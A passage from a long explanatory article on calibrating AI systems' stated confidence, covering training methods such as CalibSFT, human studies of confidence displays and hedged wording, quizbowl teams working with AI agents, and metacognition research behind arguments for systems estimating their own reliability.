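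The model now gave almost every answer one of two confidence figures. It stated 95% on 498 questions and got 77.1% of them right, and it stated 5% on 494 and got 22.3% right. It could sort its answers into good and bad, but each figure was about 17 or 18 points too extreme. A program could fix that by displaying 77% and 22% instead.

Accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than before training. Teaching the model wrong answers probably wasn't the main reason, since accuracy fell just as far in the failed version, which left them out. Cacioli chose the second design after seeing why the first failed, and tried it on only one model in a single training run, so it needs a new preregistered test.

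### Habits that survive training

Reinforcement learning can reward only the replies that a model produces. Wang and colleagues showed in September 2026 that this is a problem for reasoning models because they start training with a strong tendency to state high confidence, which the researchers call the confidence prior. In three small models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B, fewer than 5% of replies stated a confidence below 50%.

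Suppose the calibrated confidence for a hard question is 30%, but the model states 95% in 999 of 1,000 replies. Training can then rarely reward 30%, because the model almost never states it. Wang and colleagues prove that training's push toward or away from any figure is at most proportional to how often the model states that figure. If the model states one figure with probability 1 − ε, the total push on all its choices is at most 2ε, which here is 0.002. The model can therefore keep stating 95% even though the reward penalizes it.

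They trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues and saw this happen. Calibration error fell during training, but the model still used few different confidence figures for each question, and its AUROC on the training problems did not improve. It seemed to be matching its average success rate by moving between a few high figures. But on separate mathematics tests the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.82, so the model did learn something from the reward about which answers to doubt.

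Their fix, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before reinforcement learning. The model first answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model succeeds 60% of the time, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. The targets average out to the success rate (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60) while still separating right answers from wrong ones.

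About 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 100%, because the model often gets all 50 answers right or all 50 wrong. The researchers therefore select equal numbers of examples for each target, to give the model practice with the whole range. They also keep the wrong answers but use them only to teach the confidence figure, so the model learns its reasoning and answers from correct examples alone. This preserves the low-confidence examples while dealing with the problem that Cacioli's filter was meant to solve.

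This preparation improved calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement-learning methods tested. With the reward from Damani and colleagues, calibration error on eight mathematics tests fell from 14.5 points to 8.6, and the AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. Accuracy also rose slightly, from 65.3% to 67.2%.

After this training, the finest scale worked best, which was not the case for the untrained models described earlier. Calibration error on mathematics was 8.6 points when the model stated a probability to two decimal places, 14.1 when it chose a whole number from 0 to 9, and 15.9 when it chose "low", "medium" or "high".

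### Do the gains carry over to new subjects?

They do in part. The table compares calibration error, in percentage points, on subjects like those in training and on other subjects. The last two rows use the same reward, but only the final row includes the preparatory round.

| Study and training subject | Similar questions, after training | Other subjects, before | Other subjects, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
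| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 3 | 40 | 21 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 14 | 47 | 31 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics with CalibSFT | 9 | 47 | 18 |

Training with the usual reward for right answers made calibration on other subjects worse in both studies, so the direction of these changes is encouraging. But the remaining calibration errors are at least twice as large as on familiar questions. With an average gap of around 20 points, an answer given with 80% confidence could have only a 60% chance of being right, which would put it on the wrong side of many thresholds.

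Training on examples alone carried over less well to other subjects. After CalibSFT without reinforcement learning, calibration error on those subjects was 25 points, but AUROC had fallen from 0.66 to 0.61. The model had learned to state lower confidence without learning which unfamiliar questions it was likely to get wrong. Adding reinforcement learning raised the AUROC to 0.71.

The gains in Cacioli's model also seemed to transfer to MMLU, which was not part of its training. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Its accuracy also rose, from 54.2% to 77.4%, which is hard to believe for a model trained on 2,000 trivia questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured about 58% for the same model on MMLU, and 79% for Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than fifteen times as large. A grading problem may explain much of the jump, because the trained model wrote its answers in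 a new format and Cacioli used a different program to read them.

All these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than those behind leading chatbots. Larger models can answer more questions correctly, which changes how often they should express doubt, and they may start training with different tendencies.

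## Do people judge answers better when they see the confidence?

Confidence figures could help people trust each answer to the right degree and get more answers right with the system's help. Better-placed trust doesn't always lead to more right answers, though.

In the earlier example, the calibrated system shows 90% confidence on 50 questions and 50% on another 50. On their own, Ann and Ben would each get 65 of the 100 questions right. Ann finds the questions that are hard for the system hard too, while Ben finds different ones hard.

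| System's confidence | System right | Ann right | Ben right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% (50 questions) | 45 | 40 | 25 |
| 50% (50 questions) | 25 | 25 | 40 |

Without the confidence figures or any other clue to which answers are right, Ann and Ben both do best by always accepting the system's answer, which gets them 70 right each. With the figures, both know how much to trust each answer. If they accept the answers at 90% and use their own for the rest, Ben gets 45 + 40 = 85 right, while Ann gets 45 + 25 = 70, the same as before.

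### A calibrated number

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that real people can be in Ann's position. They asked 72 online workers to judge from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice records, each worker judged 40 more. For each one, the worker made a guess, then chose between that guess and a program's. Workers earned 5 cents for each right final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

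Half of the workers also saw how many times out of 10 the program was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures matched its success rate. Workers who didn't see the figures switched to the program's guess about equally often at every confidence level. Workers who saw them switched much more often when the program's confidence was above 80%, even if they had to hand over the decision without seeing its guess.

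Their trust had improved, but their final answers were no more accurate. The workers were right 65% of the time on their own and the program 75%, and the workers did worse than the program at every confidence level. On a yes-or-no question, this means that the program was right more often than the worker when they disagreed, even if its confidence was low. A worker who went by the confidence figure alone could therefore do no better than always accept the program's guess. (With only nine people in each version of the experiment, the researchers could also have missed a small gain.)

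In other experiments, seeing the AI's confidence helped people. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites 2021 work by Bansal and colleagues in which showing confidence as a number improved people's performance at answering questions and judging whether a text was positive or negative. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several decision aids and found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong.

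### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of expressing doubt in words. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that were hard to look up. Most participants saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, collected in July 2023 and selected so that half were wrong. For some of them, a random half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", or an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". Everyone could search the web.

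| What participants saw | Right, all questions | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI answers | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers, no hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure" on half | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| "It's not clear" on half | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |

(The columns come from separate statistical models, so the last two don't average exactly to the first.)

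The "I'm not sure" hedges raised people's accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, mostly because people accepted fewer wrong answers. The gain from impersonal hedges was smaller and not statistically significant. People who saw no AI answers were still the most accurate.

The experiment added hedges at random, so it doesn't show that people can use them to tell good answers from bad ones. When half of an AI's answers are wrong, anything that makes people warier is likely to help. An impersonal hedge lowered people's accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong. By these figures, random hedging would lower accuracy overall if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time.

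General warnings have a similar weakness because they don't show which answers are wrong. In an experiment with 500 people, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that information about the risks of using language models for health questions lowered trust in the models but did not make people more confident about when to rely on them.

### What readers infer from ordinary prose

Without a confidence figure, readers have to judge an answer by how it is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. In their experiments, 301 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old.

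Readers of the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60 (0.5 is chance). The models' internal signals reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained useful information that the explanations left out.

Other participants saw versions that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People's estimates rose with the confidence of the wording and with the length of the explanation, but longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

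The researchers then kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. These estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than estimates made with ordinary explanations. This is promising but indirect, because nobody used a system whose wording always matched its confidence. Participants saw all three wordings at every level of internal confidence, so they had no chance to learn that the wording could be informative.

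Better estimates might not have led to more right answers here either. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and 82% of these matched the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

### Percentages, words and colors

The largest comparison of displays found only small differences between them. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot's answer, either right or wrong, about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others saw icons for sources, with or without a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or no display.

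On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated an answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average when the display indicated high confidence and 3.62 when it indicated low confidence. The form of the display made no detectable difference to this gap. People trusted answers with a plain label slightly more than answers with a percentage, but more trust isn't an advantage when many of the answers are wrong. Because the researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right, the experiment measures how much a display sways people but doesn't test whether it helps them judge answers better.

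People who see only one screenshot have no reason to learn what a confidence figure means, and the researchers' interviews with eight chatbot users suggest that the meaning isn't obvious. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Most still preferred percentages to labels.

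Words such as "probably" are ambiguous too. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that researchers have studied how people interpret such expressions for over half a century and have repeatedly found the interpretations unstable. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced by various phrases:

| Phrase | Share who would rely on the answer |
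| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages come in steps of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could therefore be due to chance, but people clearly distinguish "not sure" from "certain". A system could use words to convey two or three levels of confidence, but not the difference between 70% and 80%.

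There is less evidence on color. Kim and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Radensky and colleagues of a music recommender that expressed confidence through wording and color. Accurate signals increased trust the most without encouraging people to rely on the system too much. Because the two were combined, the result doesn't show what color adds.

### Highlighting the doubtful parts

A single confidence number for a long answer doesn't show which parts are doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more detailed displays with 192 people, who each answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the model's answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty display, a second saw a bar for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram with a number for each step of the argument. The fourth group saw each word shaded red according to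 its uncertainty and could set a threshold to highlight only the most doubtful words.

| Display | Participants right | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% | 4.25 |
| One bar | 61.7% | 65.7% | 4.09 |
| Steps of the argument | 64.6% | 66.9% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 64.8% | 73.0% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. People who saw the diagram of the argument clicked on fewer links and did fewer web searches than people who saw no display, perhaps because the diagram made it look as if someone had already checked the answer.

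The uncertainty figures themselves may be partly to blame. The bar and the diagram used the model's stated confidence, and the shading used word probabilities. Both can be high when an answer is wrong. The researchers did not select answers with reliable figures, because they wanted to test what current methods produce. The experiment is therefore better evidence against displaying unchecked figures than against highlighting.

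Earlier results were mixed. Warren and colleagues cite one study in which answers were easier to check when each part was highlighted according to how factual it was. In another, highlighting uncertain parts made people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that when a long answer has many highlighted passages, readers still have to decide which ones matter for their purpose and are worth the time to check.

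Showing readers the evidence may help more than showing them where the doubt is. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers using a full document, a few relevant passages from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They judged the answers about as well with the passages as with the full document, and did so faster. They were also fast with the explanations, but relied too much on the AI and were less accurate. Long answers seemed to make this worse.

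### Quiz teams at the University of Maryland

Jordan Boyd-Graber's group at the University of Maryland studies quizbowl players who must decide during a game whether to trust a machine's answer. Quizbowl is a team quiz popular in American schools and universities. For *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues organized 24 games with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Each team chose two agents as teammates before each round.

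In one part of the game, a moderator reads out a question whose clues become easier, and any player or agent may interrupt with an answer. A wrong interruption costs five points and bars the whole team from answering that question. The human players can't review an agent's answer before it buzzes, but they can mute the agent for the rest of the game. One team did so after its agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a clue about a large-headed man in a multicolored top hat, when the correct answer was Christ.

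About 29% of the agents' buzzes were wrong, compared with 20% of the humans'. The researchers estimate that muting agents gained points for eight of the nine teams. Teams usually muted an agent later than they should have, after it had lost them points.

In the bonus questions, the human players first agree on an answer. They then see each AI teammate's answer, confidence figure and explanation, and give a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players correctly answered nitrogen. One of their two AI teammates answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The players kept their answer, although the wrong answer had the higher confidence figure.

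| Bonus answers | Share right |
| --- | --- |
| Human players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better agent on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Final answer | 81.7% |

The final answers were better than anyone could have achieved just by choosing between the agents' answers. These teams were more like Ben than Ann, because the question writers had tried to write questions on which humans and AI would have different weaknesses. Some of the gain may also have come from extra time to think, since no team got a second try without seeing the agents' answers.

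The confidence figures contributed little. A researcher who watched recordings of the games found that teams revising an answer cited agreement between the agents in 54.8% of these decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, the explanations in 4.4% and the confidence figures in 2.2%. Relying on confidence led to the right answer 52.3% of the time, hardly better than chance. Different people had built the agents, so one agent's 93% didn't necessarily indicate more certainty than another's 87%.

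Agreement was a more popular guide, but it could mislead players. When one agent repeated their wrong answer and the other had the right one, they failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Over the tournament, the share of times they chose correctly between agents that disagreed rose from 27% to 75%, so they seem to have learned from experience which agents to trust.

In the paper, teams missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with an agent's right one, but gave up only 1.7% of their own right answers for an agent's wrong one. These figures suggest that people believe in themselves more than they should, although Terp summarizes the paper as showing the opposite.

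The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best. As models improve, people will be able to correct them on fewer questions, and will need good confidence figures to find those questions.

### What remains untested from Watson's panel

Researchers have tested percentages and bars like those on Watson's panel, but none of these experiments tested its runner-up answers or its threshold line. The quiz teams came closest to seeing runner-up answers. They saw two rival answers, each with a confidence figure, but the answers came from separate systems. Showing runner-up answers from the same system, as Watson's panel did, might help a reader who recognizes the right answer on sight.

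The adjustable threshold in Villavicencio's experiment controlled which words stood out, not whether the system would answer. The researchers didn't test the threshold separately from the shading. A direct test would show everyone the same calibrated figures and add the runner-up answers for some people, the threshold line for others, and both for the rest.

### Objections to showing a number

One objection is that a figure such as 85% looks more precise than it is. A display can reduce this problem by rounding the figure and explaining what it counts. The workers in Zhang's study read that the program was right, for example, "8 times out of 10" about similar people, and they used that information sensibly. Using words instead of numbers makes the imprecision less obvious, but readers then have to guess what the words mean.

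People do use confidence figures in some settings. Zhang's workers, who had calibrated figures, practice and money at stake, used them. Quiz teams rarely cited theirs, but they had good reason, since the figures were almost useless for settling disagreements. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 AI users, asking a chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. Even if readers ignore the figures, a system can act on its confidence by abstaining or passing the question to an expert.

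The most serious objection to showing confidence is that people may trust a badly calibrated number, which can also distort their confidence in themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgments moved toward the confidence an AI displayed. If someone is right 60% of the time but feels 70% sure, an AI that displays 85% may make that person more overconfident, while one that displays 60% may correct the error.

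People can learn to correct for inaccurate confidence figures. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants had to predict from an AI's confidence alone whether its answer was right. Some saw figures that were too high, some saw figures that were too low, and others saw figures that were higher when the answer was less likely to be right. All these groups improved with practice. But people can only learn this way if they find out which answers were right, and someone who asks a chatbot about a drug or a contract may not find out for months, if ever. It is safer for developers to check the figures on questions like those their users ask, and to leave them out where they are inaccurate.

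Warren and colleagues suggest that displays should err toward low confidence, because confident mistakes are damaging. After they told participants whether the answer was right, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Part of that difference is probably because high confidence had already raised trust. Deliberately setting confidence figures too low would also make them miscalibrated and lead people to reject more right answers.

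## Why should a system estimate its own reliability?

Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking and using the result to control what one does next. A quiz player who doubts an answer and decides not to buzz is doing both. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition*, Josef Hart showed in 1965 that people who can't recall a name can often predict whether they will remember it. Koriat (1993) notes that such predictions are usually better than chance but far from perfect.

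### Monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide thinking into two levels. The object level carries out a task, such as searching memory for a name, and the meta-level holds a model of how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level. Control is the flow of instructions back down, which can start, continue or end an activity. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening to a telephone and control to speaking into it.

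Monitoring can exist without control, as in Nelson and Narens's example of a time traveler who can observe history but isn't allowed to affect it. Watson had both, because its strategy program used the confidence figures to decide whether to buzz. The ten language models that Wang, Zhou and colleagues told about penalties were closer to the time traveler, since they could state their confidence but almost never abstained.

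Nelson and Narens compare introspection to a telescope that may distort what it shows. The distortions matter because people act on them. In one of Nelson's experiments, students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, and then recalled only 49% of the items.

### Knowing before remembering

People seem to decide whether to search their memory based on a quick first impression. Nelson and Narens compare this to the rush to buzz in on *Jeopardy!*. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, studied this impression using arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27. Some problems came up many times, so participants gradually memorized the answers.

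Participants had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. If they chose to retrieve, they had 1.4 seconds to start answering, and if they chose to calculate, they had 20 seconds. Correct answers from memory earned much more than calculated ones. People usually chose well. Most of the time, they could answer from memory when they chose to retrieve and couldn't when they chose to calculate.

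Reder and Ritter then showed participants some familiar problems with the operation switched from multiplication to addition or the reverse. Participants had not learned the answers to these problems, but they chose to retrieve them just as often as they did for the original problems. How often they had seen the parts of a problem predicted their choice better than whether they knew its answer, which means they were judging whether the question looked familiar.

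Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, tested whether participants had mistaken the changed problem for the original and begun to recall the original's answer. They showed some problems often but asked for the answer only two times in seven. The other times, the screen cleared as soon as the participant had chosen whether to recall the answer or calculate it. People's choices still followed how familiar the problem was, not how well they could retrieve an answer. Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, found a similar result with pairs of words. Seeing the cue beforehand made people feel more sure that they knew its partner, but didn't help them recall it. In another of their experiments, though, seeing the answer beforehand also made people feel more sure.

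The rewards also encouraged people to try their memory. In *Knowing we know before we know* (Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber, 2009), which repeated the experiment, a correct answer from memory earned 50 points and a correct calculation earned 5. So even someone who always calculated correctly should have chosen memory whenever its chance of success was above 10%. Participants' answers from memory were right 20% to 45% of the time, depending on the stage of the session, so many of their failed attempts were sensible choices. But the rewards don't explain why people in the original experiment couldn't tell the changed problems from the ones they had learned.

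People can use familiarity to judge whether they know an answer because they usually know more about familiar questions. But familiarity can mislead, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku recognized Andrej Karpathy's name and credited him with a paper he hadn't written. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) propose in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* that when a question seems familiar enough, what comes to mind as people search for the answer also affects their judgment.

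### Freedom to withhold an answer

A second set of experiments looked at what people do once they have a possible answer. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) assumes that a person finds a best candidate answer, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it only if that probability reaches a threshold. Watson followed the same procedure on ordinary clues.

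In one experiment, 71 students took a test of 60 general-knowledge questions, either open or with five options. They first had to answer every question and state their confidence. They then took the same test again and could skip questions. Each right answer earned one Israeli shekel, and each wrong answer cost some students one shekel and others ten.

| | Had to answer | Could skip, error cost 1 | Could skip, error cost 10 |
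| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open questions: precision | 46.7% | 76.4% | 88.1% |
| Open questions: right answers, as a share of all questions | 46.7% | 38.0% | 38.5% |
| Five options: precision | 63.5% | 84.4% | 91.1% |
| Five options: right answers, as a share of all questions | 63.5% | 47.3% | 43.6% |

Skipping raised precision a great deal, but the students also withheld some correct answers. The table understates how much the higher penalty reduced the number of correct answers, because the students who faced it happened to know more. After adjusting for this, Koriat and Goldsmith estimate that students answered 44.6% of all questions correctly with the low penalty and 39.1% with the high one.

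The students' estimated thresholds averaged 61% when an error cost one shekel and 84% when it cost ten. The rule for when to answer gives 50% and 91%, so they adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. They also relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified. On the open questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.97 with whether they chose to answer and 0.87 with whether the answer was right.

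The second experiment shows what happens when monitoring fails. Thirty students answered a mix of ordinary questions and deceptive ones, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", which many people confidently answer with Sydney. On the ordinary questions, the students' confidence averaged 31%, and 28% of their answers were right. On the deceptive ones, confidence averaged 32%, but only 12% of answers were right, and the correlation between confidence and correctness fell from 0.90 to 0.26. The students still relied on their confidence, with a threshold of about 63% for deceptive questions and 68% for ordinary ones.

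Koriat and Goldsmith conclude that what people gain from withholding answers depends critically on how well they judge whether their answers are right. The deceptive questions were chosen to fool people, so the experiment doesn't show how often people's judgment fails this badly in ordinary life.

These findings suggest four arguments for building systems that estimate their own reliability. Some need only an accurate estimate from any source, while others may require self-knowledge, meaning that the estimate depends on information about the system's workings that an outsider with the same question and answer would lack.

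### The control argument

1. Searching further, asking for help or stopping is worthwhile on some questions and wasteful on others.
2. To choose well, a system has to distinguish these questions before anyone has checked its answer.
3. The distinction depends largely on how likely its current answer is to be right.
4. Therefore, the system needs an estimate of its own reliability.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and a further search loses 0.1 but raises the chance of being right to 90%. Answering now with confidence c earns 2c − 1 points on average, and searching first earns 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7. The system should therefore search if its confidence is below 85% and answer at once if it is above. If searching carried no penalty, the system could search every time and wouldn't need the estimate.

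A system that knows its answer is doubtful also needs to know whether searching will help. If a search would bring the chance of being right to only 50%, searching and then answering would lose 0.1 points on average, so staying silent would be better. This problem arose in Bouchard's experiments with chains of language models, where the questions one model doubted were often too hard for the next one as well.

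Doubt can also follow action. Koriat, Maayan and Nussinson (2006) found evidence that people's monitoring of their own thinking guides what they do, and that what they do also affects their monitoring. A system could likewise start every search and treat a long, unproductive one as a reason for doubt. It would then need to estimate its reliability when deciding whether to continue a search, rather than whether to begin one.

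This kind of control requires an accurate and timely signal, but not awareness or self-knowledge. Spehn and Reder (2000) argue that people mostly choose their strategies unconsciously, and Proust (2019) argues that people and animals can monitor their thinking reliably without representing it as thinking. An outside program can also supply the signal, if it does so in time. A checker that reads only finished answers can trigger a second attempt, but it can't redirect a search still in progress. A probe that reads a model's activations while the model is working might be able to.

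A harder problem is that a system can't account for kinds of error it has never encountered. In 2024, Johnson and colleagues argued in *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* that better metacognition would make AI systems more robust in unfamiliar environments, but this holds only if the system notices that the environment is unfamiliar. Reder and Ritter's participants did not notice when only the operation had changed, because the rest of the problem was familiar. A formula like Watson's has the same weakness because it learns from past mistakes when to lower its confidence.

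A system therefore also needs checks that don't depend on its own confidence estimates. For example, its operators could check a random sample of its confident answers. If a new kind of error affects 5% of those answers, a sample of 100 has about a 99% chance of including at least one such error. These checks won't prevent the first mistakes, but they can reveal that the confidence estimates are no longer reliable.

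### The information argument

1. While producing an answer, a system gathers evidence about whether the answer is right.
2. The bare answer leaves out most of this evidence.
3. People who rely on the answer could make better decisions if they had it.
4. Therefore, the system should report an estimate based on this evidence.

Viewers couldn't tell from Watson's answer "Toronto" alone that Chicago was a close second. The explanations that Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested left out similar evidence.

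The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because an outside checker might make better use of the evidence. The checker may have more knowledge of the subject, or data on how many other models failed on similar questions. In the tests of self-knowledge described earlier, such checkers often did about as well as the model itself.

The value of internal evidence depends on how much it adds to what the checker already has. Suppose a checker gives an answer a 70% chance of being right, which is odds of 7 to 3, and that among answers it rates equally, an internal signal appears twice as often with right answers as with wrong ones. If the signal is present, the odds double to 14 to 3, and the chance rises to about 82%. If instead the signal only reflects how hard the question is, and the checker's estimate already accounts for that, the chance should stay at 70%.

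The best estimate may therefore come from an outside program that can also read the system's internal signals. The argument depends on the system having useful private information, but another program can interpret that information. If the system has none, an outside estimate is just as good.

Watson also gives us reason to doubt that a system's confidence is ever knowledge of itself. Watson calculated its confidence with a trained formula that weighed evidence about dates, places and passages. Lenchner calls this confidence a "self-assessment", but one could say that the formula estimated facts about the world and that no part of it examined Watson.

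Human confidence may work in a similar way. Koriat and Goldsmith assume that people cannot directly tell whether their answers are correct and must infer it. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2000) suggest that when people reason deliberately about what they know, they may be doing the same thing as when they predict which football team will win. The Brains Blog's *How does metacognition work?* defends the related view that people who feel they know a forgotten name cannot access the name itself and rely on cues that predict success. If learned inference from indirect cues doesn't count as self-knowledge, people have much less self-knowledge than they think.

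Watson's formula also partly reflected Watson's own reliability, because its weights depended on how well Watson's scorers had separated right answers from wrong ones. A system with different scorers would have needed different weights. During a game, Watson also revised its estimate of how well it was doing in each category. It had no separate monitor to check a finished answer, since one formula both chose the answer and set the confidence. The strategy program was the clearest case of what Nelson and Narens call a meta-level.

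In their 2025 review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters concluded that people and language models can appear quite similar in how they judge their own knowledge, but that many differences remain. Because of these differences, a model's resemblance to people is limited evidence of how well it judges its own knowledge, and its confidence has to be tested on its own answers.

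### The division-of-labor argument

1. The best decision about an answer depends on how likely it is to be right and on what is at stake.
2. The system is usually in a better position to estimate the probability, and the user knows more about the stakes.
3. Therefore, the system should supply the probability and let the user decide what to do with it.

Koriat and Goldsmith's students illustrate the first premise, because those who faced the higher penalty withheld answers that the others would have given at the same confidence. A system that decides on its own whether to answer has to guess how much harm a wrong answer would do. It can't know whether someone asking about a drug is doing a crossword or about to take it, unless the person says so.

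Users also differ in how precise an answer they need, and one number attached to one answer doesn't allow for that. Slides from the University of Haifa give the example of a witness who is asked when an incident happened:

| Possible answer | How sure the witness is |
| --- | --- |
| 6:20 | A guess |
| Between 6:15 and 6:30 | Probably right |
| Between 6:00 and 7:00 | Very likely right |
| Early evening | Definitely right |

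A detective checking an alibi may need to know a time to within a quarter of an hour, while "early evening" may be enough for someone else. A system that reported only "6:20, 20% confidence" would seem almost useless to both. To divide the work well with its user, the system would need to offer less precise answers too, each with its own confidence figure, or ask how much precision the user needs.

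The reported probability is itself uncertain, so perhaps a system should also report its confidence in that probability, and so on. Nelson and Narens allow for more than two levels but say they have no need of them. A user making a single decision with no chance to learn more doesn't need them either. Suppose a system reports 70% confidence on a new kind of question, where its success rate is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. The chance that the answer is right is still 70%, and the user should act on it just as they would on a well-tested 70%.

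The second level matters when the user can find out more before deciding. Suppose a right answer gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 3, so the threshold is 60%. Relying on the answer at 70% gains 0.5 points on average. If the user could first learn which success rate applied, they would rely on the answer at 90%, gaining 1.5 points on average, and ignore it at 50%. Their overall average would then be 0.75 points, so the information is worth up to 0.25 points. The second level also matters to someone who relies on a hundred such answers together, because about 50 or about 90 will be right, but probably not about 70.

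A third level would be useful only if it changed one of these decisions, and in practice it seldom would. A display could instead add how many similar answers the figure is based on. Comparing estimates with actual results stops the regress, because those results don't depend on another estimate by the system.

An accurate 70% confidence estimate is equally useful for making a decision whether it comes from the model, a separate checker or a table of past results, so this argument doesn't require the model to have any self-knowledge.

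### The honesty argument

1. A flat statement normally implies that the speaker has good grounds for it.
2. Question-answering systems often give flat answers on weak grounds.
3. A speaker shouldn't imply better grounds than it has.
4. Therefore, a system should indicate how well supported its answers are.

An unqualified answer implies good grounds in some settings but not in others. In Final Jeopardy everyone has to answer, so an answer doesn't imply that the player knows it. Chatbot users have no such rule to go by. A chatbot may state a date it has learned and a date it has guessed in the same tone, and users will reasonably assume it has good grounds for both.

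It is less clear whether the speaker is the chatbot or the company that offers it. If a company's tests show that its chatbot is wrong on 40% of questions about local history, the company misleads people by presenting those answers as plain fact, whether or not the chatbot can detect its own errors. The company could meet its obligation to be honest with an accurate figure from any source, such as "In tests, answers like this one were right 6 times in 10."

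The honesty argument requires self-knowledge only when a model says "I'm 60% sure," which presents the figure as its own judgment. This is honest only if the words depend on the model's own assessment. If an outside program inserts the number, the reader gets accurate information, but the number doesn't reflect the model's own assessment.

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that language models can't meet this standard. When a model states its confidence, they write, it is producing more text, and it has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. They add that a model has no natural way to abstain and that calibration has to come from outside. (They are affiliated with a company that is developing the alternative they recommend.)

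This fairly describes many untrained confidence figures, but training can change them. Damani and colleagues used a reward that tied a model's stated confidence to how often it was right, and Gemini 4 Carbon rarely gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. The calibration in Damani's experiment came from outside, since researchers had the answer key, but so does the calibration of a person who learns from marked exams.

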